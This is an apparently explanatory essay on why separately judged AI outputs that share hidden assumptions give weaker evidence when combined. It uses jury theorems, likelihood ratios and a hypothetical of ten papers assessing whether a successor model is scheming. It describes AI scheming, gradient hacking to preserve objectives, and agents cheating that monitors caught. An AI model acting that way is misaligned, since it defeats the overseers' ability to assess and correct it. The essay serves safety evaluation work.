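# Combining separately judged AI outputs that share hidden assumptions: how to detect dependence across a workflow

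## How work is split among AI agents, judged in parts and put back together

An AI agent is a language model that can act over many steps by running code, searching the web, writing files and reading the results. When a task is too large for one agent, developers split it into subtasks and give these to many agents in parallel. A person or another model then judges each piece of work and gives a verdict, which is a decision or a probability. Recombination turns these verdicts into one conclusion about the whole task. The entire process, from splitting the task to recombination, is a workflow.

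Research fields and engineering firms have long worked in much the same way, with the familiar weakness that separate verdicts may not be independent. Ten favourable verdicts are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that they could have gone wrong separately. A shared assumption is a proposition that several outputs or verdicts depend on but none of them tests. If it is false, all the verdicts that depend on it can be wrong together.

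### Ten papers about one model

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a hypothetical case. A developer wants to know whether Agent N+1, the successor to its model Agent N, is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of Agent N research the question and write ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming.

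Suppose all ten papers pass review. Treated as independent evidence, they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the persona selection model, which holds that training picks out one character, the helpful assistant, from the many that a language model has learned to imitate, and that one can predict the model's behaviour by asking what that character would do. If this account does not hold for Agent N+1, all ten papers lose their value as evidence, and scheming is much more probable than the combined figure suggests. This could happen even if every reviewer was careful, since the reviewer of the fourth paper, for example, saw a sound experiment interpreted in a way that the whole field accepts.

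The developer wants to use the ten papers to make an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on many research outputs, of the probability that an AI system is safe in a stated sense (here, that it is not scheming). The assessment could be a structured safety case, a risk report or one person's judgment. A mistake in it is hard to undo. Once deployed, Agent N+1 helps assess Agent N+2, so a bad assessment can damage the next one. Most sciences recover from errors of judgment because later experiments contradict them. Here, the contradicting evidence could be the behaviour of a misaligned system already in use.

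### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a reviewer passes 90 of every 100 sound papers and 30 of every 100 flawed ones. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, in favor of the paper being sound. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. A paper that started at even odds of being sound moves to 3 to 1 after one pass, a probability of 75%.

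Now add a second reviewer with the same error rates. If the two verdicts are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{two passes})}{P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{two passes})} = \frac{1}{1} \times 3 \times 3 = 9$$

If two reviewers pass a paper and their verdicts are conditionally independent, the probability that the paper is sound rises to 90%. Conditional independence means that once you know whether the paper is sound, learning one verdict doesn't help you predict the other. Of 100 flawed papers, the first reviewer passes 30 and the second passes 30% of those, which leaves 9. Of 100 sound papers, 81 pass both reviews. So 81 of the 90 papers that pass both reviews are sound.

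Suppose instead that the second reviewer shares the first one's blind spots and passes exactly the same papers. Then 90 sound papers and 30 flawed ones pass twice, and the probability that a paper passed by both is sound stays at 75%. Each reviewer has the same error rates as before, so checking their track records separately would not reveal the shared blind spots.

The word "conditional" matters because good reviewers often agree even when they work separately. In the independent case above, with equal numbers of sound and flawed papers, each reviewer passes 60% of all papers but 75% of those the other has passed, because both respond to quality. If they made mistakes on the same papers more often than expected from their error rates, that would reveal dependence.

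Combining the ten papers requires an estimate of how often all ten would look reassuring if Agent N+1 were scheming. Multiplying their likelihood ratios assumes that their errors are independent, but one wrong account of how models behave could cause all ten errors.

### Wrong papers and wrong combinations

An overall safety assessment can fail because one of its papers is wrong but passed review. Bowkis and colleagues call this an output-level failure. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the experiment's purpose to the model under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a human reviewer might not think to look for it. Training agents on human approval can make such errors harder to find, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

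An aggregation-level failure can happen even if each of the ten papers is correct up to its stated uncertainty, because whoever combines them may treat the uncertainties as unrelated. If every paper warns that the persona selection model might not hold, someone who reads this shared doubt as ten separate doubts will conclude that they are very unlikely to all come true, and will end up far too confident. Reviewing each paper more strictly does not help, since the mistake is in how the papers were combined.

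The two failures are harder to separate in practice. A paper that depends on the persona selection model but leaves this dependence out of its stated uncertainty is itself overconfident, which a reviewer could in principle catch. But a reviewer who shares the assumption probably won't, and the damage depends on how many other papers have the same fault.

Bowkis and colleagues trace the correlation partly to the agents themselves. Copies of one model share weights, architecture and training data. They may also have been trained against the same reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, and inherited its biases. If that program gave higher scores to confident write-ups, all ten papers would tend to overstate their results.

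Human reviewers also share biases. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues cite this as an example of how wrong expert judgment can be. A panel of those physicists would presumably have approved many papers that assumed the aether existed, and adding more of them to the panel would not have changed much.

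The remaining source is the research process, where work can share assumptions, methods and conceptual frameworks. The persona selection model is one example. In a simpler case, two papers use the same interpretability technique (a method for reading a model's internal activity), and both go wrong if the technique gives inaccurate results. This overlap is easy to spot because both papers name the technique.

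Other overlaps are harder to see, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, whether the first lands heads, whether the second lands heads, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of these facts determine the third. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to gradient hack, that is, to steer its own training so that its objectives survive, every paper that had treated this as out of scope would fail at once, including papers that had seemed unrelated.

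An agent could pick out a few key papers to simplify the pattern of dependence, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgment about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also expect correlation to be worse among AI researchers than among human ones, because AI researchers share weights and produce so much output. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it.

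### When a computer does the recombining

Some workflows avoid most of this problem. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but anyone can tell whether the answer is right. The difficulty comes from fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Weighing ten related papers is one example.

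The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of divided work whose parts can be checked exactly. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote in 11 days. They used Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Early attempts went badly because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The effort succeeded after the project switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents used its graph of statements to choose what to prove next, and the final proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

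Nobody had to weigh 29,500 verdicts, because if every part has a proof and the parts fit, the whole theorem follows by deduction. An agent can rely on another agent's theorem only as stated. It doesn't matter how alike the agents are, because even if they all had the same misconception about a step, the kernel would reject that step every time. An unproved assumption must appear either as a condition in the theorem's statement or as an axiom, and Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses. This proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. All the theorems depend on the kernel, so a fault in it could affect any of them, but it is one program, which people can examine once.

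Both people and AI agents have divided up work on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's staff directed dozens of agents, which rewrote it in Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems this exposed were minor, such as misprints or dropped hypotheses, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that somebody had to resolve. The theorem held, but decades of human review, much of it article by article, had left those gaps in place.

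A proof can pass a formal check even if its theorem was stated wrongly. Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that acceptance does not establish that the statement captures what mathematicians meant. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Paul Erdős's problem 124. In the Lean community's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the statement. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Aristotle had correctly proved this weaker version.

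Models can also easily make such mistakes when translating ordinary mathematics into Lean. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) built a test set of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, some with deliberate errors such as a dropped hypothesis. Checking that the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the faulty translations, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. Their own method compares what a formal statement implies, and what implies it, with what the original should imply. It caught 89.6% of the faulty translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the good ones.

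The practical answer so far is to have a program check the proof and people check the statement being proved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open conjectures in which a program accepts a proof only if it proves a statement identical to a trusted copy. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed each of the 18 statements that came from automatic translation. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a similar program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Lean's main library. People still need to use judgment, but mainly on a short statement and its definitions. Judgment can't be limited in this way for the ten papers on scheming, because deciding how each result bears on Agent N+1 also requires it.

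### How far agents already do alignment research

The ten papers are imaginary, but agents already do part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for training methods that reduce measurable faults in small open models, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false). A separate evaluator scored each method. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults the researchers had ideas for, although the researchers had no chance to refine theirs. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. All of these tasks come with a score, and Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

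Their agents also worked from a common literature survey and could read one another's results on a forum. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the dominant literature. Sharing results probably helped. The best method closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect sycophancy score with the forum, and 17.1% in a single trial without it. The convergence did not distort the scores, because the evaluator tested each trained model on examples the agents never saw. But someone without such scores would be misled if they took the 98% as many researchers independently reaching the same view.

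## When agreement is independent confirmation and when it is not

Agreement among verdicts is independent confirmation when the verdicts are conditionally independent, so that each one adds its full weight. To see what this requires, take a claim H and two verdicts in its favour, V₁ and V₂. Their joint likelihood ratio always splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(V_1, V_2 \mid H)}{P(V_1, V_2 \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(V_1 \mid H)}{P(V_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(V_2 \mid V_1, H)}{P(V_2 \mid V_1, \neg H)}$$

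The right-hand side is the likelihood ratio of V₁ alone multiplied by the likelihood ratio of V₂ given V₁, which measures what V₂ adds once V₁ is known. If the verdicts are conditionally independent, the second factor is V₂'s own likelihood ratio. With more than two verdicts, each has to be conditionally independent of all the earlier ones together, not only of each one separately.

In practice, the trouble usually comes from the case where H is false. For the ten papers, how much the second adds to the first depends on how likely it would be to look reassuring if Agent N+1 were scheming and the first had already failed to reveal it.

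### Judges who never talk

People call judges independent when the judges did not communicate, when nothing influenced both of them, or when their verdicts are conditionally independent given the truth. Only the third condition makes agreement independent confirmation. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish these conditions using causal networks, diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects, to study when jury theorems hold. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, for example, majorities become more reliable as groups grow.

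One of their examples is a trial in which sunny weather makes every juror think better of the defendant. Suppose the jurors never discuss the case, you know that the defendant is innocent, and the first juror votes to acquit. That vote is evidence that the weather is sunny, and so that the second juror will also vote to acquit. The votes are dependent even though you know the truth and neither juror influenced the other.

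Like the weather, good evidence can make people's judgments dependent. Jurors usually see the same fingerprints and hear the same witnesses, so if all the witnesses lie, the jurors will tend to make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe a team of doctors who must decide whether a woman is pregnant, using a test that has given a rare false negative. Adding doctors to the team doesn't make the test more accurate. Shared training similarly influences agents that run in separate sandboxes, even though they can't influence one another.

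Non-communication ensures that no verdict causes another. This guarantees only that the verdicts are independent once you hold fixed all their common causes, such as the weather and the evidence. To use this, you need to know what the common causes are.

Verdicts can also be dependent without any common cause. In another of their examples, an intelligence agency knows that two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Two agents who cannot contact each other each watch one suspect and predict a meeting if that suspect leaves. Suppose each suspect leaves half the time, whatever the other does. When there is no meeting, it is equally likely that only the first suspect left, only the second left, or neither did, so the second agent wrongly predicts a meeting in a third of these cases. But if the first agent wrongly predicted a meeting, the second did not, because the suspects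 would have met if both had left.

In this case, dependence makes agreement stronger evidence. Each prediction of a meeting has a likelihood ratio of 3, so treating the two as independent would give a combined ratio of 9, but two predictions of a meeting make it certain that there will be one.

Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four notions of independence by what one holds fixed. All the conditions below assume that no verdict causes another.

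| What you hold fixed | When the verdicts are then independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They have no common cause at all |
| The truth | The truth is their only common cause |
| All common causes | Always |
| The truth and all common causes | The truth is not a joint effect of different verdicts or of their separate causes |

Two judgments independently confirm a claim only if, once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one judgment doesn't help you predict the other. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the causal conditions for this "quite special and of limited real-world significance", and AI agents with the same weights seem unlikely to meet them.

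### Followers who add nothing and followers who add something

Communication between judges raises a different problem, because one may simply repeat the other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a layperson should give more trust to the side with more experts when experts disagree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru believes H, a follower is certain to believe it too, whether or not H is true. The follower's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds of H unchanged, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. Similarly, a fourth person who uncritically repeats a rumour is no better evidence for it than the first.

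A follower who sometimes disagrees can be just as useless. Goldman calls someone a non-discriminating reflector if they are as likely to go along with the first expert when H is false as when it is true. The reviewer described earlier passes 90 of every 100 sound papers and 30 of every 100 flawed ones. If a second reviewer reads the first one's report and goes along with a pass 80% of the time, regardless of the paper's quality, then 72 sound papers and 24 flawed ones pass twice, and the odds that a passed paper is sound are still 3 to 1. The reviewers' disagreement about a fifth of the papers that the first one passed is just noise, though it might look like a good sign.

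A second reviewer's pass adds evidence only if, once the first reviewer has passed the paper, the second is more likely to pass it when it is sound than when it is flawed. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second reviewer might reach a verdict by a separate method, such as a new experiment. Or they might start from the first reviewer's reasons, look for objections the first reviewer never considered, and agree only after answering them.

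According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people who rely on someone else usually exercise some judgment in doing so, and that their agreement then counts for something. Barnett's example is a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth, who is right five times out of six. Suppose Chad checks what he copies, has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake, and never spoils a correct answer. An answer they share then has a 10/11 chance of being right, or about 91%. That is better than the 83% for Beth alone, but worse than the 96% they would reach if Chad were equally reliable and worked independently.

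Chad might also check Beth's general reliability and then copy her exam answer without evaluating it. Barnett points out that the useful information is Chad's good opinion of Beth. If you already know his opinion, his copied answer adds nothing. The same applies when a judge in a workflow looks up an agent's track record and then accepts the agent's conclusion.

David Coady objects more broadly in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic does hold for anyone who is a non-discriminating reflector. But how many followers are is an empirical question, and knowing that someone read another person's verdict first doesn't show that they are one.

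Judgments can also be redundant without copying. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut, all using the same rule, which is right 90% of the time and which they never misapply. They may have discovered the rule separately and never met. If they all judge a particular chicken to be male, you should be 90% confident that it is, the same as if only one of them had judged it. If one other person uses a different, equally reliable rule based on head movements and judges the chicken to be female, you should consider the two answers equally likely.

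Barnett concludes that one opinion is completely dependent on another if you could be certain in advance what the first would be, given the second. Dependence is therefore relative to what you know. An opinion can also depend on a group of opinions. If Dawn asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one, she may be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds nothing once you have theirs. Likewise, if a model summarises three reviews by majority, it would be a mistake to count its summary as a fourth review.

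### Robust results and shared falsehoods

Scientists often try to reach the same result by different means. Philosophers of science call a result robust if it survives such changes, and robustness analysis is the study of which changes it survives. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* traces the best-known early discussion to the biologist Richard Levins, who in 1966 recommended the method for simplified models. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every simplified model contains falsehoods, but if models with different falsehoods lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of them.

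William Wimsatt, a philosopher of science, supported this with a simple calculation. If several methods have the same probability of failing, and they fail independently, the probability that they all fail is that number raised to the power of the number of methods. Five methods that each fail one time in five would all fail only once in 3,125.

The calculation is badly wrong if the methods can fail for a common reason. Wimsatt called the result pseudo-robustness. His main example was a set of mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. The models agreed in predicting that group selection would be weak. But the biologist Michael Wade reviewed them and found that they shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection. His own experiments with flour beetles showed that it could have large effects. The case against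 group selection would have looked strong to anyone who had only counted the models.

Economists also rely on agreement among idealised models, and philosophers disagree about its value. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni argue that deriving a result again under different idealisations guards against error, because it shows that the result does not depend on particular falsehoods. They don't claim this is an empirical test. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova respond that such robustness analysis is useful for discovering hypotheses but not, as Schupbach summarises their view, for justifying them.

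It seems to matter a great deal which assumptions the models vary. Suppose six models of a market differ in many ways but all assume that traders know every price. Their agreement is a good reason to think that their differences don't matter, but no reason to think that traders know every price. If that is the assumption in doubt, a seventh model that shares it won't help much. Kuorikoski and colleagues are right that varying an assumption can remove a real worry, but Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's scepticism looks justified whenever the main worry is about an assumption that every model shares.

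Schupbach thinks that philosophers have focused too much on independence. On his proposal, a new method helps when it rules out an explanation that the previous ones left standing. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jostling about in water and first suspected that the motion was peculiar to that pollen. He tried pollen from other plants, and the motion persisted. He then tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and those particles moved too, which counted against the idea that a vital force in living matter was responsible. These experiments were far from independent, since a fault in the way Brown suspended the particles could have affected all of them, but each new one was still useful because it ruled out another explanation.

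On this account, a new method can add support for the favoured hypothesis if that hypothesis leads you to expect the same result again, while a rival explanation of the earlier agreement leads you to expect a different one. If the same result recurs, the rival becomes less plausible. How much support the favoured hypothesis gains depends on how plausible the rival was beforehand and how well the rival fitted the earlier results.

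Suppose that after reading the ten papers, you think there is an 80% chance that Agent N+1 is not scheming, a 15% chance that it is scheming and the papers missed it because the persona selection model is wrong, and a 5% chance that it is scheming and they missed it for some other reason. An eleventh paper that relies on the persona selection model would look reassuring in all three cases, so it would not change these probabilities. Now suppose instead that the eleventh paper uses a method that would almost certainly detect the scheming in the second case. If this paper is also reassuring, the probability of the second case falls to almost zero, and the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming rises to about 94%, even if the method could not detect scheming in the third case.

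This is compatible with the arithmetic of independent confirmation. The eleventh paper adds weight because, even after ten reassuring papers, its result would be less likely if Agent N+1 were scheming. The harder problem is that someone has to think of the rival explanation first, and nobody will try to rule out an assumption they haven't noticed.

### When one instrument is better than two

Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, find that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail when the instruments are unreliable. The thesis is that more varied supporting evidence confirms a hypothesis more than less varied evidence does, as the examples above all seem to suggest.

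Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, work through the details. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth, and you don't know which. Let *r* be the probability that it is reliable and *a* the probability that a randomiser gives a positive report. If you are testing a single prediction of the hypothesis, positive reports from two independent instruments are better than two from the same instrument only if

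$$2(1-a)(1-r) < 1$$

Suppose the claim you are testing starts at even odds, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable (*r* = 0.2), and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report at random 20% of the time (*a* = 0.2). Two positive reports from one instrument raise the claim's probability to 88%, but one positive report from each of two instruments raises it only to 84%. This is because agreement between one instrument's reports is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so seeing two raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 20% to 76%. With two instruments, you have only one report from each and less reason to trust either. If *r* and *a* are both 0.5, repeated positive reports are weaker evidence of reliability, and using two instruments raises the claim's probability to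 90%, compared with 83% for one.

The same effect can work against a hypothesis when one instrument tests several of its predictions. Suppose the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable and is otherwise a randomiser that gives a positive report 90% of the time. Each prediction comes true 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Starting from even odds, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 56%. A positive report on a second prediction then lowers it to 53%, because it makes it more likely that the instrument is a randomiser. Someone who uses a single model to judge every part of a task could face the same problem if the model approves nearly everything.

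How far these results apply to shared assumptions depends on how judges go wrong. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, finds that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random, although degrees of independence complicate this result. A false assumption usually acts more like a bias because it tends to push a judge towards the same wrong answer each time, so asking the same judge again tells us little about its reliability. For the ten papers, a different method is probably more useful than another paper of the same kind.

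### A newspaper, two thermometers and the age of a rock

Ludwig Wittgenstein joked about a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true. After reading one copy, he can be almost certain what the next will contain, whether or not the report is true, so the second copy adds no evidence for the report. It would be useful evidence for a different claim, such as that the first copy is not a forgery, so whether evidence is independent depends on the claim being tested.

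Agreement between two readings is weaker evidence when they share a possible source of error. Suppose a technician has calibrated two thermometers against the same standard, and you use them to check whether a vat of milk has reached 72 degrees. If the milk is hot enough, both will show it. But there is a 10% chance that the standard was faulty in a way that makes both thermometers show 72 degrees in cooler milk, and each thermometer also has a separate 10% chance of its own fault with the same effect. If the milk is too cool, each thermometer will wrongly show 72 degrees 19% of the time, and both will do so 10.9% of the time. Two readings of 72 degrees therefore have a joint likelihood ratio of about 9, whereas multiplying their separate ratios would give about 28.

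The second thermometer makes a fault in the first a less likely explanation, but it doesn't help rule out a fault in the standard. For that you would need a thermometer with a different calibration. Alternatively, if you discovered that the standard made both thermometers read exactly three degrees too high, you could subtract three from each reading. The remaining errors would be separate, so the corrected readings would be conditionally independent given the fault in the standard, which is their common cause.

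Suppose that two laboratories date a rock using different radioactive elements, and both find that it is more than a billion years old. Both assume that radioactive decay rates have stayed constant, which is extremely well established. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that this assumption is false and would make a younger rock look this old, and that each laboratory has a separate 10% chance of making an error with the same effect. The joint likelihood ratio in favor of the rock being that old is about 91, while multiplying the separate ratios would give 98. The results are still dependent, but treating them as independent does little harm.

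This depends on the assumption being as secure as people think, and people can be wrong about that, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether. It also depends on the number of results. If ten laboratories agreed, multiplying their individual chances of error would put the chance of them all being wrong about a younger rock at roughly one in nine billion, but the chance that the shared assumption is false makes it at least one in a thousand.

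## What one shared assumption does to the strength of agreement

In 1785 Condorcet published a theorem that makes agreement look very powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for an odd number of judges voting on a yes-or-no question. If each judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and whether one is right is independent of whether the others are, then adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right. That likelihood approaches 1 as the panel grows, because the share of right votes in a large panel settles close to each judge's probability of being right, which is more than half.

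Suppose nine judges are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five of them happen to err on the same question:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.1^k \times 0.9^{9-k} \approx 0.0009$$

If nine judges are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.09% of questions, or one in 1,100. If all the errors instead come from a shared blind spot that makes every judge wrong on the same 10% of questions, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and would be even with 9,000 judges who shared that blind spot.

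Usually only some of the errors have a common source. Suppose the blind spot makes every judge wrong on 1% of questions, and on the rest the judges err independently, often enough to keep each one's overall error rate at 10%. The blind spot then accounts for only a tenth of each judge's errors, but the majority of nine is wrong 1.06% of the time, about twelve times as often as if all errors were independent. Adding judges can remove only the 0.06% that comes from independent errors.

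Condorcet's theorem does not apply to the questions that the blind spot affects, even if you consider them separately from the rest. Errors are independent within each group, but every judge is wrong on the affected questions, so the theorem's other condition, that judges are right more often than not, fails there. The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also picks out circumstances in which everyone does badly. In a revised theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. The same reasoning gives a limit of 99% for the judges with the 1% blind spot.

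### Ten papers and one framework

A shared assumption has a larger effect on likelihood ratios, because their product grows quickly. Suppose each of the ten papers about Agent N+1 would be reassuring with probability 0.9 if the model is not scheming and 0.3 if it is. Each reassuring paper then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiplying all ten gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone who started at even odds would put the probability of scheming at about one in 59,000.

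But suppose there is a 20% chance that the persona selection model is false, whether or not Agent N+1 is scheming. If it is false, each paper is reassuring with probability 0.9 either way. The likelihood ratio of *n* reassuring papers is then

$$\frac{0.9^n}{0.8 \times 0.3^n + 0.2 \times 0.9^n} = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 3^{-n}}$$

| Reassuring papers | Multiplying ratios of 3 | Allowing for the shared framework |
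|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.0 |

With ten papers, the correct ratio is about 5, so the probability of scheming falls only from one in two to one in six. The first three papers account for most of that drop.

The ceiling of 5 comes from the 20%. Let *q* be the probability that the framework is false if Agent N+1 is scheming. The papers could all be reassuring about a scheming model because the framework is false, and if a false framework makes a scheming model look just as good as a safe one, this happens with probability *q* × P(all reassuring | not scheming). The total probability that they are all reassuring about a scheming model is at least this large, so

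$$\frac{P(\text{all reassuring} \mid \text{not scheming})}{P(\text{all reassuring} \mid \text{scheming})} \leq \frac{1}{q}$$

Neither the number of papers nor their quality appears in this limit. If each paper had only a 1% chance of being reassuring about a scheming model when the framework is true, a single paper would have a ratio of 4.8 and the next nine would add almost nothing. Testing the framework would help far more. If that reduced *q* from 20% to 2%, the same ten papers would have a ratio of 50. (Doubt about the assumptions of an argument leg, which is one line of argument with its own evidence and assumptions, limits its force in the same way.)

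*q* should be the probability that the framework is false *if the model is scheming*. This is easy to confuse with researchers' general doubt about the framework, but it may be much higher. Under the persona selection model, we would expect a helpful assistant, so scheming would be some evidence against that account. If *q* is 50%, the ceiling is 2.

The ceiling is firm only if, when the framework is false, each paper is as likely to be reassuring about a scheming model as about a safe one. If the probability for a scheming model is then 0.8 instead of 0.9, ten papers give a ratio of 16 and forty give about 556. Adding papers does eventually help in that case, but slowly, and even a difference as small as 0.8 against 0.9 would be hard to justify when the field's main theory is wrong.

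### When more agreement lowers confidence

Further agreement can eventually count against a claim, as with the instrument that might be a randomiser. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a Roman pot equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops that added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

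The probability that the pot is British rises to 95% after five positive results in a row, then falls to 62% after twenty. An ordinary British pot tests positive 70% of the time, so it would very probably have given at least one negative result in twenty tests. An unbroken run therefore suggests that the pot is one of the treated ones, for which the test is useless. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if the judges condemned him unanimously.

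This doesn't happen to the ten papers as described, because a safe model gets a reassuring paper with probability 0.9 whether the framework is true or false. It would happen if a paper that relies on a true framework were reassuring about a safe model only 70% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged. The likelihood ratio would then peak at 2.5 with three reassuring papers and fall to 1.3 with ten. So how suspicious ten out of ten should look depends on how often sound experiments of this kind give a false alarm, which someone could measure on models already known to be safe.

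### How many independent verdicts the dependent ones are worth

Statisticians often summarise dependence as an effective number of verdicts, the number of independent verdicts that would carry as much information as the dependent ones in hand. To derive it, score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *e* be the error rate of every judge and *r* the mean error correlation, the degree to which pairs of judges are wrong on the same items beyond what their error rates predict. Each score has variance *e*(1 − *e*), and each pair of scores has an average covariance of *re*(1 − *e*). Adding up the *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then dividing by *n*², gives the variance of the share of wrong verdicts:

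$$\text{Var} = \frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

For *m* independent verdicts the variance would be *e*(1 − *e*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

As the number of verdicts *n* grows, the number of independent verdicts they are worth, *m*, approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, nine verdicts are worth five independent ones, and adding more can never make them worth more than ten. Even a correlation of 0.01 sets the limit at 100. Kohli (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which would put the limit at about 2.6.

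In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a decision-maker who combines numerical estimates from sources whose errors are correlated. They found that dependent sources are together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". The value of each additional source can also fall very quickly.

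Asking one model the same question many times runs into a similar limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the samples are correlated because some questions are harder than others, and that with more samples, the accuracy of the most popular answer approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. Voting does better when there are many possible wrong answers, because wrong votes are then split among them. This helps little if a shared assumption keeps producing the same wrong answer.

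The effective number describes how much the share of wrong verdicts varies, and it is easy to read too much into it. For the judges with the 1% blind spot, the error correlation is exactly 1/11, so the effective number for an unlimited panel is eleven. A majority of eleven independent judges would be wrong 0.03% of the time, but a majority of the unlimited panel is wrong 1% of the time, over thirty times as often. Although the formula gets the variance right, a rare event in which every judge fails is much more dangerous than the same variance spread over many small fluctuations.

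Likelihood ratios have the same problem. If Agent N+1 is scheming, the correlation between reassuring papers in the example above is 0.24, which makes ten papers equivalent to 3.2 independent ones. Raising one paper's true ratio of 2.1 to the power 3.2 gives about 11, still more than twice the correct figure.

### The worst case for a majority

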